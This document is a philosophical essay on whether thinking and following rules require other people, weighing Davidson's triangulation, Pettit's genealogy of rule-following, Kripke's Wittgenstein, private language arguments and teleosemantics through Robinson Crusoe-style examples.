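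A circle of this kind can be harmless. Buying and selling can't be explained without each other, yet every buyer does need a seller. But everyone already accepts this about buyers, whereas Davidson's critics don't accept that every thinker needs someone to talk to, so that claim needs an argument that doesn't assume it. Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, describes hers as a *reductio*, an argument that assumes something in order to refute it. She grants the solitary woman thoughts and asks whether these could give her the concept of objectivity. She answers that they couldn't, because the woman would have the only say in any disagreement with herself, and concludes that the woman had no thoughts after all. The argument is legitimate in form and avoids the charge of circularity, but it rests on the claim about the blackberry bush, which Ludwig's reply puts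 in doubt.

Ludwig also finds a potentially more damaging circularity. Davidson assumed that something describable independently of a person's thoughts determines what those thoughts are, because he held that language is public and thought is inseparable from it. But triangulation was supposed to help show that thought requires language. Verheggen, quoting Wright, answers that philosophers should not give up too quickly on asking what meaning consists in. That is a good reason to look for an account of thought, but it doesn't show that the right account must exclude solitary thinkers.

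To test whether a second person helps settle what someone thinks, Ludwig imagines that sand, sea water and coconuts on a desert island happen to form an exact copy of a living person. The copy, Robin, seems to look for food, seems disappointed by an empty blackberry bush, and arranges rocks on the beach into the word HELP. If a visitor came, she would at once produce what sounded like fluent English. A second island has copies of Robin and her best friend, who meet and appear to argue over a bush. There is an obvious way to interpret everyone on both islands, but suppose that a bizarre interpretation also fits the solitary Robin, so that the facts about her leave open what she thinks. A matching bizarre interpretation should then fit the friend, and the two interpretations should still agree after the meeting. So if the facts don't settle what Robin thinks when she is alone, they don't settle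 what she and her friend think either.

Verheggen complains that Ludwig considers these people only from outside, asking whether an observer could make sense of their behaviour. She thinks that nobody could interpret even the pair without interacting with them. She also thinks that imagining someone who does everything we do gives her a language without explaining how she could have acquired it. This would be a good reply to someone who wanted to construct thought from behaviour alone. But Ludwig requires only that, if the pair think and Robin doesn't, some difference in their actual and potential behaviour accounts for it. Davidson accepted that thought depends on such facts about behaviour, even though it can't be reduced to them. Verheggen can point out that the pair have talked to each other. But Robin would talk in the same way to anyone who arrived, so Verheggen has to show why it matters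 that nobody has.

### How much history a thinker needs

Davidson concludes that a thinker must have interacted with others in the past, so he could allow that a castaway still thinks. Montminy compares what Robinson says on seeing a banana before and after he first meets Friday. Davidson didn't claim that Friday teaches Robinson to attend to bananas. If only Robinson's history has changed, Montminy sees no reason why his word should be about bananas only after the meeting. The ability to triangulate would be enough for Davidson's arguments. Similarly, if being red is a matter of how normal observers would judge a surface, a surface can be red although nobody has ever looked at it.

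History does sometimes make a thing what it is. A perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery because the bank didn't print it. Davidson believed something like this about thought. He imagined that lightning struck a dead tree and produced a replica of him, which he called Swampman, and he denied that it would have thoughts, because it lacked the right history of causal contact with the world. Even if he was right, Robinson may still have thoughts, since he has been seeing, picking and eating bananas all his life. The example shows at most that thinkers need a history with things, but Davidson needed to show that they also need a history with other people.

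Verheggen requires "numerous" occasions of linguistic triangulation, not just one. On these occasions, the speaker comes to recognise through disagreements that things can differ from how they appear. The speaker need not have triangulated on everything she talks about. She might mean table by "table" without ever having discussed a table with anyone, if she fixed the meanings of some other words by triangulating. Davidson likewise required only a history that leads back, directly or indirectly, to such occasions.

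Neither of them says how many occasions it takes, and it is hard to see how a non-reductive account could. That need not be an objection, because nobody can name the day a child begins to talk. But a child's abilities grow over that time, whereas Robinson can already do everything before Friday's first visit that he can do after the tenth. So if he begins to think somewhere in between, it makes no difference to what he can do.

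So the constitutive claim that survives is still the weaker one, that thinkers must be able to communicate. Even that depends on the doubtful premises that thinkers need the concept of objective truth and that only language can supply it. The causal claim is more plausible. A real child left alone would probably not develop Robinson's vocabulary, and much of what Davidson says about learning words from someone who sees the same things fairly describes how children do it. But whether the causal claim is true is a question for psychologists, and Davidson's arguments don't establish it.

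Triangulation best supports the claim that interacting with speakers gives an interpreter evidence of what they mean. The interpreter who asked about the hidden rabbit can learn more by leading the speaker round the tree and asking him again. Verheggen goes further, saying that no one could interpret speakers without interacting with them. But Ludwig points out that an interpreter who knew a creature's surroundings and all of its dispositions could interpret it without interacting with it. Actual interpreters never know that much, and asking a question is often the quickest way to find out what someone would say.

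## Pettit on how people come to follow rules together

Pettit relies on other people to explain how someone can *try* to get things right, which is a more specific use than Davidson made of them. He doesn't need conversation to explain what beliefs are about, because he thinks a creature can have beliefs without ever having dealt with another mind. A person who is asked whether a crossword is a game can think it over carefully and still get it wrong, yet hardly anyone can say what a game is. So Pettit asks how she can aim at a property that she can't define.

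### Aiming without a definition

A person following a basic rule has no definition to apply. Pettit compares following such a rule to tying shoelaces. A child learning to tie her laces makes each finger movement on purpose. Once she is good at it, she still ties her laces on purpose, but she gives no thought to her fingers. In the same way, a person follows a basic rule intentionally, but not by doing something else intentionally.

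Boghossian (2005), in *Rules, Meaning and Intention*, objects to the requirement that rule-following be intentional. Suppose a man adopts the rule of answering every email as soon as it arrives. To act on it, he has to notice that an email has arrived and conclude that he should answer it. Drawing that conclusion means following another rule, the one for reasoning from "if" statements. If following that rule also meant acting on an intention, he would have to draw a conclusion from that intention too, and so on without end. Boghossian infers that people follow some rules without having formed an intention to.

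One reply is that a person can judge that a crossword is a game without inferring this from her intention, just as a child tying her shoelaces can make the next loop without reasoning her way to it, so no regress starts. This reply is less convincing for the rules of inference themselves, since hardly anyone tries to follow those, and Pettit sets aside the more general problem about them.

People seldom think hard about what to call things, but they can keep *standby control* over their habits, as a cowboy does over cattle he steers only when they stray. This requires that an odd result catch the person's attention, as when something she took for a tomato tastes spicy, and that she then be ready to stop and look properly. She can have standby control only if she is able to exercise it, so Pettit concentrates on cases in which a person actively tries to get the classification right.

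Pettit, in *Pettit's Wittgenstein*, distinguishes his problem from one that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about anything that represents the world. Suppose a woman watches a fight and takes it for a game. We could say that she is mistaken, or that her idea was of games-or-fights all along and she is right. Fodor wanted to know what makes the first description correct, and the same question arises for a pigeon that pecks at a square door. Pettit asks a further question, which is how a creature can be guided by the difference between being right and being wrong, so that it can act on a desire to be right. He assumes that the pigeon's beliefs can be false. His view that belief doesn't depend on other minds therefore needs an answer to Fodor that doesn't appeal to them.

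### The account of 1990

Pettit first proposed a solution in *The reality of rule-following* (1990). He returned to it a few months later in *Affirming the reality of rule-following* (1990) and developed it in his book *The Common Mind* (1993). Watts (2012), in *The Exemplification of Rules*, describes the problem as how a finite set of examples can represent one determinate rule, given that indefinitely many rules fit them. Pettit's solution has three steps:

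1. Examples that fit many rules can still exemplify just one of them for a particular person.
2. They do so if they give her an inclination to go on in a certain way.
3. The rule they exemplify for her is the one that her inclination matches in the actual world, when it operates in favourable conditions.

Suppose a child sees people playing chess, tag and patience, and hears adults call each of them a game. She is then inclined to call hopscotch a game but not to call a funeral one, although she has no theory of what chess and tag have in common. According to Pettit, her inclination picks out a rule for her. She can still misapply the rule if she is tired or has seen only part of what is going on.

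Pettit's account then depends on which conditions are favourable. On his account, people find this out by resolving disagreements between their own judgements at different times and between different people's judgements. A man buys a coat that looks black to him in a dim shop, and outdoors it looks navy blue. He assumes that the coat hasn't changed, so he concludes that one of his judgements was wrong and learns to distrust the shop's lighting. If he and his wife disagree about the coat, they can reason the same way. Conditions count as unfavourable if treating them that way would do most to bring people's use of the word into agreement in the long run. Since the man needs nobody else to correct his first impression, the account seems to leave room for someone who follows rules alone.

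Boghossian thinks this is too close to the dispositionalism that Kripke attacked, and he complains that Pettit doesn't address the objection about sums too long to read. He also argues that the explanation of favourable conditions is circular. On Pettit's account, what a word stands for depends on how people use it in favourable conditions. But nobody can tell which conditions are favourable without knowing whether the word stands for, say, a shape or a texture, because the shape of a large object is easiest to judge from some way off and its texture from close up.

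Pettit could say that people don't need to know this in advance, because they can learn it from patterns in their disagreements. People standing a hundred metres from a wall will disagree about whether it is rough, and people with their hands on it will mostly agree. This helps in many cases, but not if distance misleads everyone in the same way. A square tower can look round to everyone far away. Observers could agree by trusting either the distant view or the near one, so agreement doesn't settle which is better.

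By 2023 Pettit was saying that the fault in a disagreement is whatever would best explain it, assuming that both parties are responding to the same pattern and have had the same training. This account handles the tower example better. The corners are too small to make out from a distance, which explains how someone could miss them, whereas standing close to a tower doesn't make people see corners that aren't there. But people must already know a good deal about towers and eyes before they can tell who is mistaken.

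Boghossian also wondered why Pettit saw a difficulty. Pettit allows that creatures can have beliefs, desires and intentions before they follow any rules. A creature that can think an email will be long if it comes from a lawyer should, it seems, also be able to intend to answer an email if one comes. Much of Pettit's later account can serve as a reply, because he distinguishes beliefs about particular things from beliefs about their properties there.

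### From triangular doors to tigroos

Pettit's 2023 account is a *pragmatic genealogy*, a story about how creatures would come to have some ability or institution and what it would do for them. David Lewis explained conventions this way in 1969, using the example of people who must decide which side of the road to take when they meet. Each does what worked last time, the others come to expect it, and soon they have a convention that nobody proposed. Pettit imagines *humanoids*, who are like human beings except that they don't yet follow rules. He argues that ways of life they share with us would make it *robustly likely* that they would start to, meaning that it wouldn't take a lucky accident.

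The humanoids begin with *sensitization*, a learned readiness to respond in the same way to new instances of a pattern. A dog that has learned to expect an outing when it hears "Walk" will respond to the word in any voice or accent. Pettit's pigeon recognises new triangular doors without needing a formula, through a process in its brain that it cannot consult. As with the robot, this is enough for the pigeon to have beliefs. The humanoids have many more, such as beliefs about which plants nourish them and which animals hunt them.

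Pettit agrees with Kripke that a reliable disposition is not enough for following a rule. A pigeon trained to peck at triangular doors has beliefs about particular doors but none about triangularity. Its brain represents the property, which explains why it pecks, but the pigeon can't attend to that representation. If trainers taught it to make a sound, "troor", whenever it saw a triangular door, people who heard the sound could learn that the door was triangular, but the bird wouldn't be using it to mark a property. A reply to Boghossian can start here. The intention to call something a game only if it is one is partly about the property of being a game, and sensitization alone doesn't enable a creature to form such an intention.

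Human beings also act together. If a swimmer is in trouble, strangers on a beach may link arms to form a chain into the water, each relying on the others to see the same plan. Tomasello argues that between about 400,000 and 150,000 years ago, human ancestors had to forage together to survive. He adds that children between one and three roll balls back and forth and build towers with a partner, and protest if the partner doesn't do what they expect. To hunt or play with someone, a humanoid must think about the kind of animal they are after or the kind of game they are playing, and assume that her partner has the same kind in mind. She thus becomes able to have beliefs about kinds.

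Names would make joint action much easier. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, though perhaps automatically. A chimpanzee that wants a stick from the next enclosure will reach for it until its neighbour understands and hands it over. Since some animals use distinct sounds for different things and others communicate intentionally, Pettit thinks that the humanoids would come to use sounds intentionally as names. They might say "tigroo" when they see an animal of a certain kind, and hearers would take the speaker to believe that a tigroo was present.

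A humanoid who says "tigroo" of tigroos may not be following a rule, even if she looks as if she is. Suppose that two humanoids see an animal in the grass, and one says "tigroo" while the other says nothing and won't join the hunt. They may be puzzled, but so far they have no reason to think that one of them has made a mistake, and they could just give up the hunt. Each may be using the word for whatever strikes her as a tigroo. Joint action would then give her a kind to think about, but she couldn't be wrong about what belongs to it. Pettit says that each is playing her own "spot-the-tigroo game", which she can't lose.

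In Pettit's view, teaching and learning supply this. Kim Sterelny, a philosopher who studies human evolution, dates full apprenticeship in skills such as toolmaking and foraging to a few hundred thousand years ago. He thinks the young were already learning by trial and error among their elders' finished and half-finished tools a couple of million years ago. Pettit argues that teachers and learners must treat each other as able to recognise the same things, since the lessons would otherwise be pointless. So if two of them disagree about the animal in the grass, they will probably conclude that one of them has missed a tigroo or mistaken something else for one, rather than that they had different kinds in mind. Since both have been trained, something must be interfering. Perhaps the grass hides too much of the animal from one of them, or something is wrong with her eyes.

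The humanoid can now try to follow a rule and get it wrong. She goes by her own sense of what a tigroo is like only on the condition that nothing is interfering with it, and she has learned that something may be. This is *interactive rule-following*, in which treating disagreement as a sign of someone's mistake makes it possible for people to aim at a rule and miss it. Unlike the creatures in Davidson's triangle, both humanoids had beliefs about the animal before they compared their judgments.

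Pettit compares their grasp of the kind to the way a group of friends might know a path across a mountain park. None of them could draw or describe the path, but at each landmark they all have a fairly reliable sense of where to go next. If somebody turns the wrong way, the others object and they talk it over. They can set out to follow the path, knowing that they may still get lost.

### Going along with the majority

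When two people disagree, it is sometimes obvious who is wrong, because one of them is too far away to see clearly. When it isn't obvious, Pettit thinks it is natural to ask other people and accept what most of them say. The majority can't be wrong about matters of convention, such as whether a telephone booth counts as a box, because that depends on what people are prepared to call a box. On other matters, the majority's view is only good evidence. Someone who sees a colour differently from everybody else is more likely to be colour-blind than to be the only person who sees it properly.

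Pettit insists that his humanoids defer to the majority in order to be right about a property they are all trying to track, not "just for the sake of social ease". The difference would show in what they did later. Suppose a woman gives up her view that an animal is a tigroo because eleven companions say it is a boar, and then learns that the eleven saw it only at dusk. She has a reason to reopen the question if she deferred in order to be right, but not if she deferred in order to get along. Pettit expects the humanoids to become familiar with common sources of error, such as poor light, so that they could tell that someone's judgement was suspect without checking how many others agreed with it.

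Pettit and Kripke's Wittgenstein differ mainly over whether Jones really follows a rule. On Kripke's account, no fact about Jones makes it true that she means plus. As Pettit reads that account, saying that she follows a rule only expresses approval of her. On Pettit's own view, she really is following a rule, and her neighbours' answers are evidence of whether she has kept to it.

Some disagreements will never end. People may agree to leave a case undecided, or each side may go on believing that some unnoticed factor is misleading the other. They may also conclude that the property has no sharp boundary there, as with baldness. That conclusion would be awkward for addition, where even sums too long for anyone to do are supposed to have an answer.

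Pettit has to allow that a whole population can be wrong too. He holds that something is red if and only if it is disposed to look red to competent observers in ideal conditions. He doesn't claim that this is what "red" means, since people think of red as a plain feature of surfaces. He accepts this biconditional because someone who wasn't disposed to call things red when they looked red to her, and she had no reason to suspect her eyes or the light, would hardly understand the word. It follows that competent people can't be wrong if nothing is hindering them, but no person or generation can be sure that nothing is, because new hindrances keep turning up.

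Pettit gives the example of a recent suggestion that human eyes have become more sensitive to violet, so that earlier generations missed the colour, which would explain why it only began to appear in paintings from the 1860s. This is not the best example, because if nobody's eyes were sensitive to violet, earlier people were not aware of any such property, and it is odd to say that they were trying to track it and failed. A clearer case would be a village whose weavers sort their cloth under orange lamps. They all agree about which cloths match, but they are wrong, as they would find out if they took the cloth outdoors. On Pettit's account they are wrong even before anyone checks, because what counts is how the cloth would look in good conditions.

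Haugeland's example of people who classed whales as fish is harder for Pettit. Sailors with good eyesight could see a whale close up in good light and still call it a fish. If Pettit treated their ignorance of anatomy as a kind of limited evidence, "ideal conditions" would mean knowing everything relevant, and it would be hard to answer Boghossian's complaint that the phrase just means whatever it takes to be right. A better reply is that experts can define the property of being a fish. Pettit allows that some properties are basic for most people but not for experts, and ordinary speakers can defer to zoologists as they defer to the person with the better view.

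### Whether the story assumes what it explains

Alexander Miller suggested in *The Philosophy of Language* (2018) that Pettit's earlier genealogy might be circular, because it presupposes the rule-following it is meant to explain. Pettit describes his 2023 paper as a possible response. Someone might still suspect a circle, because a teacher who corrects a learner seems already to have a right way of doing things in mind. Humanoids who defer to others in order to be right about tigroos also seem already to be trying to track a property, which is what Pettit says following a rule is.

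Pettit replies that it is enough for the humanoids to be disposed, perhaps unwittingly, to act as if there were a common pattern, as if they could both recognise it, and as if any disagreement meant that something was misleading one of them. They needn't reason their way to these conclusions. When they disagree, they go closer, ask somebody else and sometimes change their minds. On his view, creatures who do this regularly are following basic rules, even if they have never thought about rules.

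The reply works only if one can describe this behaviour without assuming that the humanoids are trying to be right. Starlings in a flock adjust to the birds around them, and nobody supposes that they defer for the sake of truth. But the humanoids would also discount witnesses who couldn't see, and would hold out against the majority if they could point to something misleading it. Pettit can state these facts about what they would do without using the notion of a rule, so the charge of circularity against the teaching stage doesn't seem to succeed.

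The objection is stronger against joint action. Pettit argues that creatures who hunt together must be able to think about the kind of animal they are hunting, because otherwise they couldn't plan the hunt. Even if he is right, this doesn't explain how creatures without that ability could start planning hunts. He allows that joint action and names may have helped each other develop. That is plausible, but it is more a guess about history than an explanation of how thinking about kinds is possible.

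O'Madagain (2026), in *Philip Pettit, When Minds Converse*, reviews the book in which Pettit extends the method to other human abilities, and defends the method by comparing it with natural selection. A change in the environment can explain why a trait spread through a species without being the mechanism that first produced it. Similarly, Pettit mainly argues that talking to others put creatures under pressure to develop certain abilities, not that they think with words. This lets O'Madagain answer Fodor's objection that nobody can learn a word for something without already being able to represent it. The same reasoning applies to joint action, since a need to hunt together could favour creatures that could think about kinds, however they came by the ability. But this explains why the ability would spread without explaining what it consists in, which makes it harder for Pettit to claim that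 following a rule just is taking part in the practices he describes.

### Likely but not necessary

A genealogy of this kind shows that creatures in certain circumstances would probably come to follow rules, but not that they couldn't have done so otherwise, as Pettit admits in a footnote. An individual humanoid might notice that her responses vary over time, work out what sometimes interferes with them, and try to track the property that shows up when nothing interferes. He calls this conceivable in principle "but hardly robustly likely", and adds that the property might be peculiar to her, as in the private rule-following that Blackburn and Azzouni defend.

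This concession matters more than its place in a footnote suggests. The lone humanoid intends to track a property, may fail, and knows that she may fail, so she meets all of Pettit's conditions for following a rule. If she is possible, the constitutive claim about rule-following is false. A constitutive claim about *shared* rules remains, since two people can hardly be trying to track a pattern that is there for both of them if neither treats the other's judgement as bearing on her own. Pettit also has less reason than he supposes to think the solitary route unlikely, since a castaway who mistook a pepper for a tomato would be surprised too.

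In *When Minds Converse*, Pettit considers a wider range of abilities, including reasoning and holding people responsible. One of them is *judgement*, which he understands as forming beliefs by deliberately looking for evidence. O'Madagain explains the argument with two hunters, one of whom says the deer are in the valley and the other that they are on the mountain. They can't hunt together until they settle this, so each has to produce evidence. People who expect such challenges will learn to check before they speak.

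In an interview with the physicist and podcast host Sean Carroll, Pettit described a somewhat different route. Someone who looks up to answer another person's question about an animal in the distance also finds out for herself what it is, and she may then start to ask herself such questions. He said that a dog's beliefs change all the time as it runs about, but that it makes no effort to form them. He also said that language is "constitutively important" for thinking in this sense, and that a baby who grew up without speech would not develop a human soul. These are bolder claims than he made in the footnote. The claim about the baby may well be true, but it is causal, so establishing it would take evidence about children, not a story about humanoids.

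Some evidence comes from a study in which O'Madagain and his colleagues gave three- and five-year-olds two clues to the location of a marble that they could use in a game. When the second clue contradicted the first, three-year-olds went with the second and didn't look for more evidence. In another version, each child had one clue and then saw a partner with a conflicting clue choose differently. The children were now significantly more likely to check. Pettit would predict this, since it took a disagreement with someone else to make the youngest children doubt what they had seen.

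Great apes, by contrast, looked again when their own clues conflicted, more often than the three-year-olds did, but largely ignored a partner who chose differently. O'Madagain concludes that there may be several ways to acquire judgement, some of which don't depend on other individuals. A hunting animal that checks again when the signs of its prey conflict will catch more than one that follows the latest sign.

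The experiment counts against Pettit's suggestion that only creatures who talk seek out evidence on purpose. It is weaker evidence about rule-following, because an ape can look again to find out where the food is without thinking about any kind of thing or trying to apply a word correctly. But the ape does have to notice that its impressions conflict and hold off until it has found out more, which is how the solitary humanoid in Pettit's footnote would have to begin. O'Madagain also cites a 2025 study in which chimpanzees gave up a belief when they discovered that their evidence for it was faulty. This comes closer to recognising that something has interfered with one's judgement. Chimpanzees live in groups, however, so neither study shows what an animal would do if it had always been alone.

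## Whether someone alone from birth could follow a rule

Nobody would raise a child in isolation to see whether she came to follow rules, so philosophers argue about imaginary cases, usually versions of Robinson Crusoe. Daniel Defoe's Crusoe grew up in York and could speak, count and keep accounts long before his shipwreck. But Montminy's Robinson, the man who says "banana", has been alone since birth, so he must have made up any words he has.

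Since Davidson made thought depend on past conversation, he could grant thought to the castaway but not to Robinson. John Heil suggested a milder condition, that a thinker need only have interpreters available. Montminy replies that this condition doesn't separate the two men, who differ only in their pasts, since interpreters are no more available to the castaway before he meets Friday than to Robinson.

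On the view Kripke found in Wittgenstein, we may say that either man follows rules if he passes the tests we apply to one another, whatever his past. When we say so, Kripke wrote, "we are taking him into our community". Kripke's Wittgenstein rejects the idea that someone "considered in isolation" follows a rule, and he would reject it even for someone living among others in London. Humphrey (1996), in *Kripke’s Wittgenstein and the Impossibility of Private Language*, argues that critics missed this distinction between being considered in isolation and living alone, partly through Kripke's fault, when they accused him of ruling out any language that merely happens to have one speaker.

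Michael Dummett imagined a man alone from birth who finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it whenever he likes, perhaps with the help of diagrams he has drawn. Blackburn can't see what the phrase "considered in isolation" adds to this case. Anyone who describes the man uses standards she shares with her own community, but she also uses shared standards to describe a tree on his island, and the tree would be there whatever anybody thought. Likewise, the man would have been following a method even if nobody had ever heard of him.

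Kripke's Wittgenstein could accept this, since people who are entitled to say that the man is following a method now are also entitled to say that he was following it before they arrived. But then the community only provides the standards by which others describe him, and the account doesn't show that he needed company. So Kripke's view allows a solitary person more than is commonly thought, and much more than Davidson's does.

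### The diary

Wittgenstein's own argument about being right and seeming right concerns a man who keeps a diary. In section 258 of the *Investigations*, the man decides to write "S" in a calendar on every day he has a certain sensation. Nothing that other people could observe, such as a wince or a rash, goes with it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The man tries to give "S" a meaning by concentrating on the sensation when he has it.
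2. He succeeds only if there is then a right and a wrong way for him to use "S" in future.
3. On later days, nothing decides whether he has used "S" rightly except how it seems to him.
4. Where whatever seems right is right, there is no such thing as being right.

Therefore, he has not given "S" a meaning.

He might say that he can check his present impression against his memory of the first sensation. Wittgenstein compared a similar move to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

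Wittgenstein's private language argument may not apply to someone who is merely alone. It concerns a language that nobody else *could* understand, because its words refer to what only the speaker can know. In section 243, he also imagines people who speak only to themselves as they work, and says an explorer might manage to translate their speech. A visitor could likewise learn Robinson Crusoe's word for coconuts by watching what he picks up.

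Section 202, however, comes well before the diary and seems more general. It says that nobody can follow a rule "privately", because thinking one was following it would then be the same as following it. Kripke took the argument against private language to be essentially complete by this point, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* traces this to his view that judging what someone means involves a community. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, some earlier commentators had also concluded that language must be social. But they shared an orthodox understanding of the argument, and Kripke departed from it by turning the argument into a sceptical problem about all meaning, public or private. Wright, too, had once treated the private language argument as part of the discussion of rules, but by 1984 he had come to think this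 misleading.

Blackburn accepts the claim in section 202 that thinking one is following a rule is different from following it, but he denies that Wittgenstein has shown the section's other claim, that nobody can follow a rule privately. Wittgenstein says that following a rule is a practice, which Christopher Peacocke took to mean the practice of a community. Blackburn replies that nobody has yet argued for that restriction. A practice must be something one can do well or badly, and solving a Rubik's cube alone meets this condition.

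### What a solitary practice provides

Blackburn defends even the man with the diary. In Wittgenstein's story, it makes no difference to the man whether he writes "S" on the right days. When Wittgenstein does give "S" a use, the man finds that his blood pressure rises whenever he writes it, which other people can measure. Blackburn complains that this skips a case in between, in which the man uses "S" for his own purposes, such as predicting his sensations. Suppose S is a kind of headache, and he has found that lying in the dark cures it but makes his other headaches worse. One day he writes "S", lies down and feels worse, so he suspects it wasn't S after all. Blackburn says the idea that whatever seems right is right is "ludicrous" to someone with a project like this.

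He also argues more generally that the members of a community are related to one another much as one person's earlier and later selves are. A sceptic who asks what makes it true that Jones uses "plus" today as she did yesterday can equally ask what makes it true that she and her neighbour use it alike. If the neighbours may reply that they simply regard each other as understanding the same rule, Jones may regard her earlier self in the same way.

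The headache example is less convincing than this general argument, because the man could also decide that darkness doesn't always cure S, and the sensation has gone by the time he wonders. Robinson is in a better position. If he takes a stone for a coconut, he can pick it up and try to crack it, and he can examine it again tomorrow. Montminy suggests other ways Robinson could discover mistakes. For example, every stone he has thrown into the pond has sunk, but today one bounces because the pond has frozen. Or he sees a distant horse that seems to have three legs and imagines how it would look from the side.

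Azzouni (2009), in *The Rule-Following Paradox and the Impossibility of Private Rule-Following*, gives the most detailed defence of the solitary rule-follower. He accepts most of Kripke's objections to explaining meaning by dispositions, but denies that they give a community any advantage over an individual. He begins with a Crusoe who cannot make mistakes. Crusoe lives on coconuts, which grow where dangerous animals live, and has taught himself to count them so that he knows how many days he can stay at home. He means by each word whatever he is disposed to apply it to. This policy would often get him into trouble in a world like ours, so Azzouni imagines a world where all coconuts are exactly alike, as are all tigers and all trees, and gives Crusoe faultless eyesight and arithmetic.

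This Crusoe has no use for the idea that he might mistake something else for a coconut. He can still be ignorant of some things, such as how many coconuts are in a tree he hasn't looked at. He can also use his words to reason and plan, so Azzouni concludes that he has a useful private language. Azzouni compares Crusoe's words with "pain", which people use perfectly well although it's hard to see how they could be wrong about their own pain. Since Crusoe can't fail, he isn't following rules in Pettit's sense, and Azzouni admits that saying he does is a slight abuse of terminology. But if the case is coherent, it counts against Davidson, because it describes someone who thinks without the idea of error.

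Azzouni's next Crusoe lives in the same world but is less reliable. When he is tired or has drunk too much of his home-made liquor, he calls some squirrels "coconuts", and they bite him. Since he can tell when he is tired, he learns to trust only what he would say when rested. Azzouni doesn't let him explain this by saying that his rested words match the real kinds of things in the world, because he can compare his words with the world only by using them. He knows only that he does better going by what he says when rested than by what he says when tired. What counts as doing better depends on what he wants, and a Crusoe who hoped to die in an accident might prefer to go by what he says when tired, but whether he gets what he wants doesn't depend on what he thinks.

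This man can try to call things "coconuts" only when his rested self would. He may fail by forgetting how tired he is, and he knows that he may fail. He therefore seems to follow a rule in Pettit's sense without ever having met anyone. Pettit conceded this possibility in a footnote, and the example makes it much more concrete.

Success is a limited test, however. Azzouni also imagines that Crusoe *quounts*, which is like counting except that he says a pile of 57 contains 5. Friday could then buy all 57 coconuts from him for five sardines. Even alone, Crusoe would suffer, because he would go out among the tigers when he had plenty to eat. But if quounting differed from counting only for piles larger than any he will ever collect, he would never suffer, and a community's agreement wouldn't expose the difference either.

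### A sense of how to go on

Azzouni's Crusoe learns from what happens after he uses a word. But a child who has seen 2, 4, 6 and writes 8 usually feels that 8 belongs there before anything confirms it. Ginsborg thinks this feeling of fit is a genuine attitude, not just a pleasant sensation, and that it comes before rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her view, someone means something by a word if she is disposed to use it in certain circumstances and takes those uses to be appropriate. The child can take it that she ought to write 8, given what came before, without having grasped any rule that makes 8 correct. Ginsborg calls this "ought" primitive, and it is supposed to distinguish the child from a machine that prints the same numbers. Brandom thinks people create norms by treating one another as committed to things, but for Ginsborg the most basic norms are natural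 to human beings, so nothing in her account seems to require other people.

Ginsborg's account does raise Wittgenstein's question again. If the correct uses of a word are those that a person is disposed to find appropriate, it is unclear how a use could seem right to her and be wrong. Sultanescu gives the example of someone who sees an artwork that looks like a table and says "table". The speaker is disposed to say this and finds it appropriate, so Ginsborg seems unable to explain what mistake the speaker has made. Reiland replies that the speaker has used the word properly and is mistaken only about the object. That seems right, but he finds a related difficulty. One person might say "table" because she takes the artwork for a table, and another because she has decided to use the word for imitations too. Both respond in the same way and feel that their response fits, so Ginsborg's account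 seems unable to distinguish them. Distinguishing these cases would be no easier if the speaker were solitary.

Other critics apply Kripke's puzzle to the feeling itself. Perhaps the child takes 8 to be "quorrect", which means correct until some future date but not after. Ginsborg answers that the primitive notion of correctness isn't open to this kind of doubt. Reiland thinks she needs to say more, and suggests explaining how evolution could have given people this notion. Burge similarly holds that in perception, minds represent ordinary bodies rather than some bent alternative because they evolved to do so.

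### What a frog's brain is for

In the 1980s, Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed theories on which biological functions provide a standard of correctness. The function of a heart is to pump blood, because animals have hearts today as a result of their ancestors' hearts pumping blood. A heart that stops has failed to perform its function, even though nobody set that standard.

The same can be true of states of the brain. A frog snaps at small dark things that move across its field of view. Its ancestors caught flies this way, so the brain state that triggers the frog's tongue is supposed to occur when there is a fly. If the frog snaps at a moving lead pellet, it has misrepresented the pellet as a fly. A frog that hatched in a tank and never met another frog would make the same error. On this theory, the frog must have had ancestors, but it need not have interacted with them.

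Millikan used this idea against Kripke's sceptic in 1990. A male hoverfly chasing a female turns through an angle that depends on where her image falls on his eye and how fast it moves. A sceptic can invent a bent rule that fits every turn any hoverfly has made but differs from the ordinary rule for some angle that none of them has met. Millikan replies that the bent part of this rule does not help explain how the fly's ancestors caught their mates. The function of the fly's nervous system is whatever explains their success, so its function is not to follow the bent rule.

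Fodor objected that functions leave content indeterminate. Where frogs evolved, the small dark things that moved past them were mostly flies, so a mechanism for catching small dark moving things was also a mechanism for catching flies. Natural selection favoured frogs that snapped at them, whichever way we describe the target. But the description determines whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, because a pellet is a small dark moving thing but not a fly.

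Millikan answers by looking at how the rest of the frog uses the signal. Swallowing helped the frog's ancestors only when they swallowed food, so the signal means food. Dretske was more doubtful about very simple creatures. Some bacteria steer by the earth's magnetic field and so keep to water with little oxygen, and he saw no clear reason to say that they detect the safe water and not just the direction of the field. He thought an animal that could learn new signs of the same thing was different. Its state can't be about a fixed list of signs, because the list keeps growing while the thing they indicate stays the same. Robinson, who knows bananas by sight, smell and touch, would be such an animal.

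These replies may not settle whether the frog's state is about flies, insects or food, so some indeterminacy probably remains. But the pellet is none of these, so the frog is wrong in each case. The objection is serious only if "small dark moving thing" is as good a description of what the state is about, and Millikan has a reason to think it isn't. If she is right, Fodor's question has an answer that doesn't appeal to other minds, which is what Pettit needed for his pigeon. But functions don't explain how anyone follows a rule. The frog isn't trying to classify pellets correctly, and it doesn't suspect that it may have got one wrong.

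### Checking one's own answers

Suppose that Robinson sorts berries into ripe and unripe by their colour and gets one in ten wrong. Suppose too that his errors are independent, so that being wrong on one look makes him no more likely to be wrong on the next. If he looks at each berry three times and goes by the majority, he is wrong only when he errs at least twice:

- Exactly two of the three looks are wrong: 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027
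- All three looks are wrong: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

These add up to 0.028, so he now misjudges 2.8 per cent of the berries instead of 10 per cent. With five looks he would misjudge about 0.9 per cent. A panel of three people who were each independently wrong one time in ten would also be wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. This supports Blackburn's comparison between a community and the stages of one person.

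Repeated checks help only to the extent that their errors are independent. In Wittgenstein's example, extra copies of the same newspaper are useless as a check because a misprint in one copy is in all of them. If Robinson is tired all afternoon, or remembers his first answer and sticks to it, his three looks may be little more reliable than one. He can reduce the problem by waiting until the next day, moving into better light, or putting each berry in a covered pot so that he can't see how he sorted it before.

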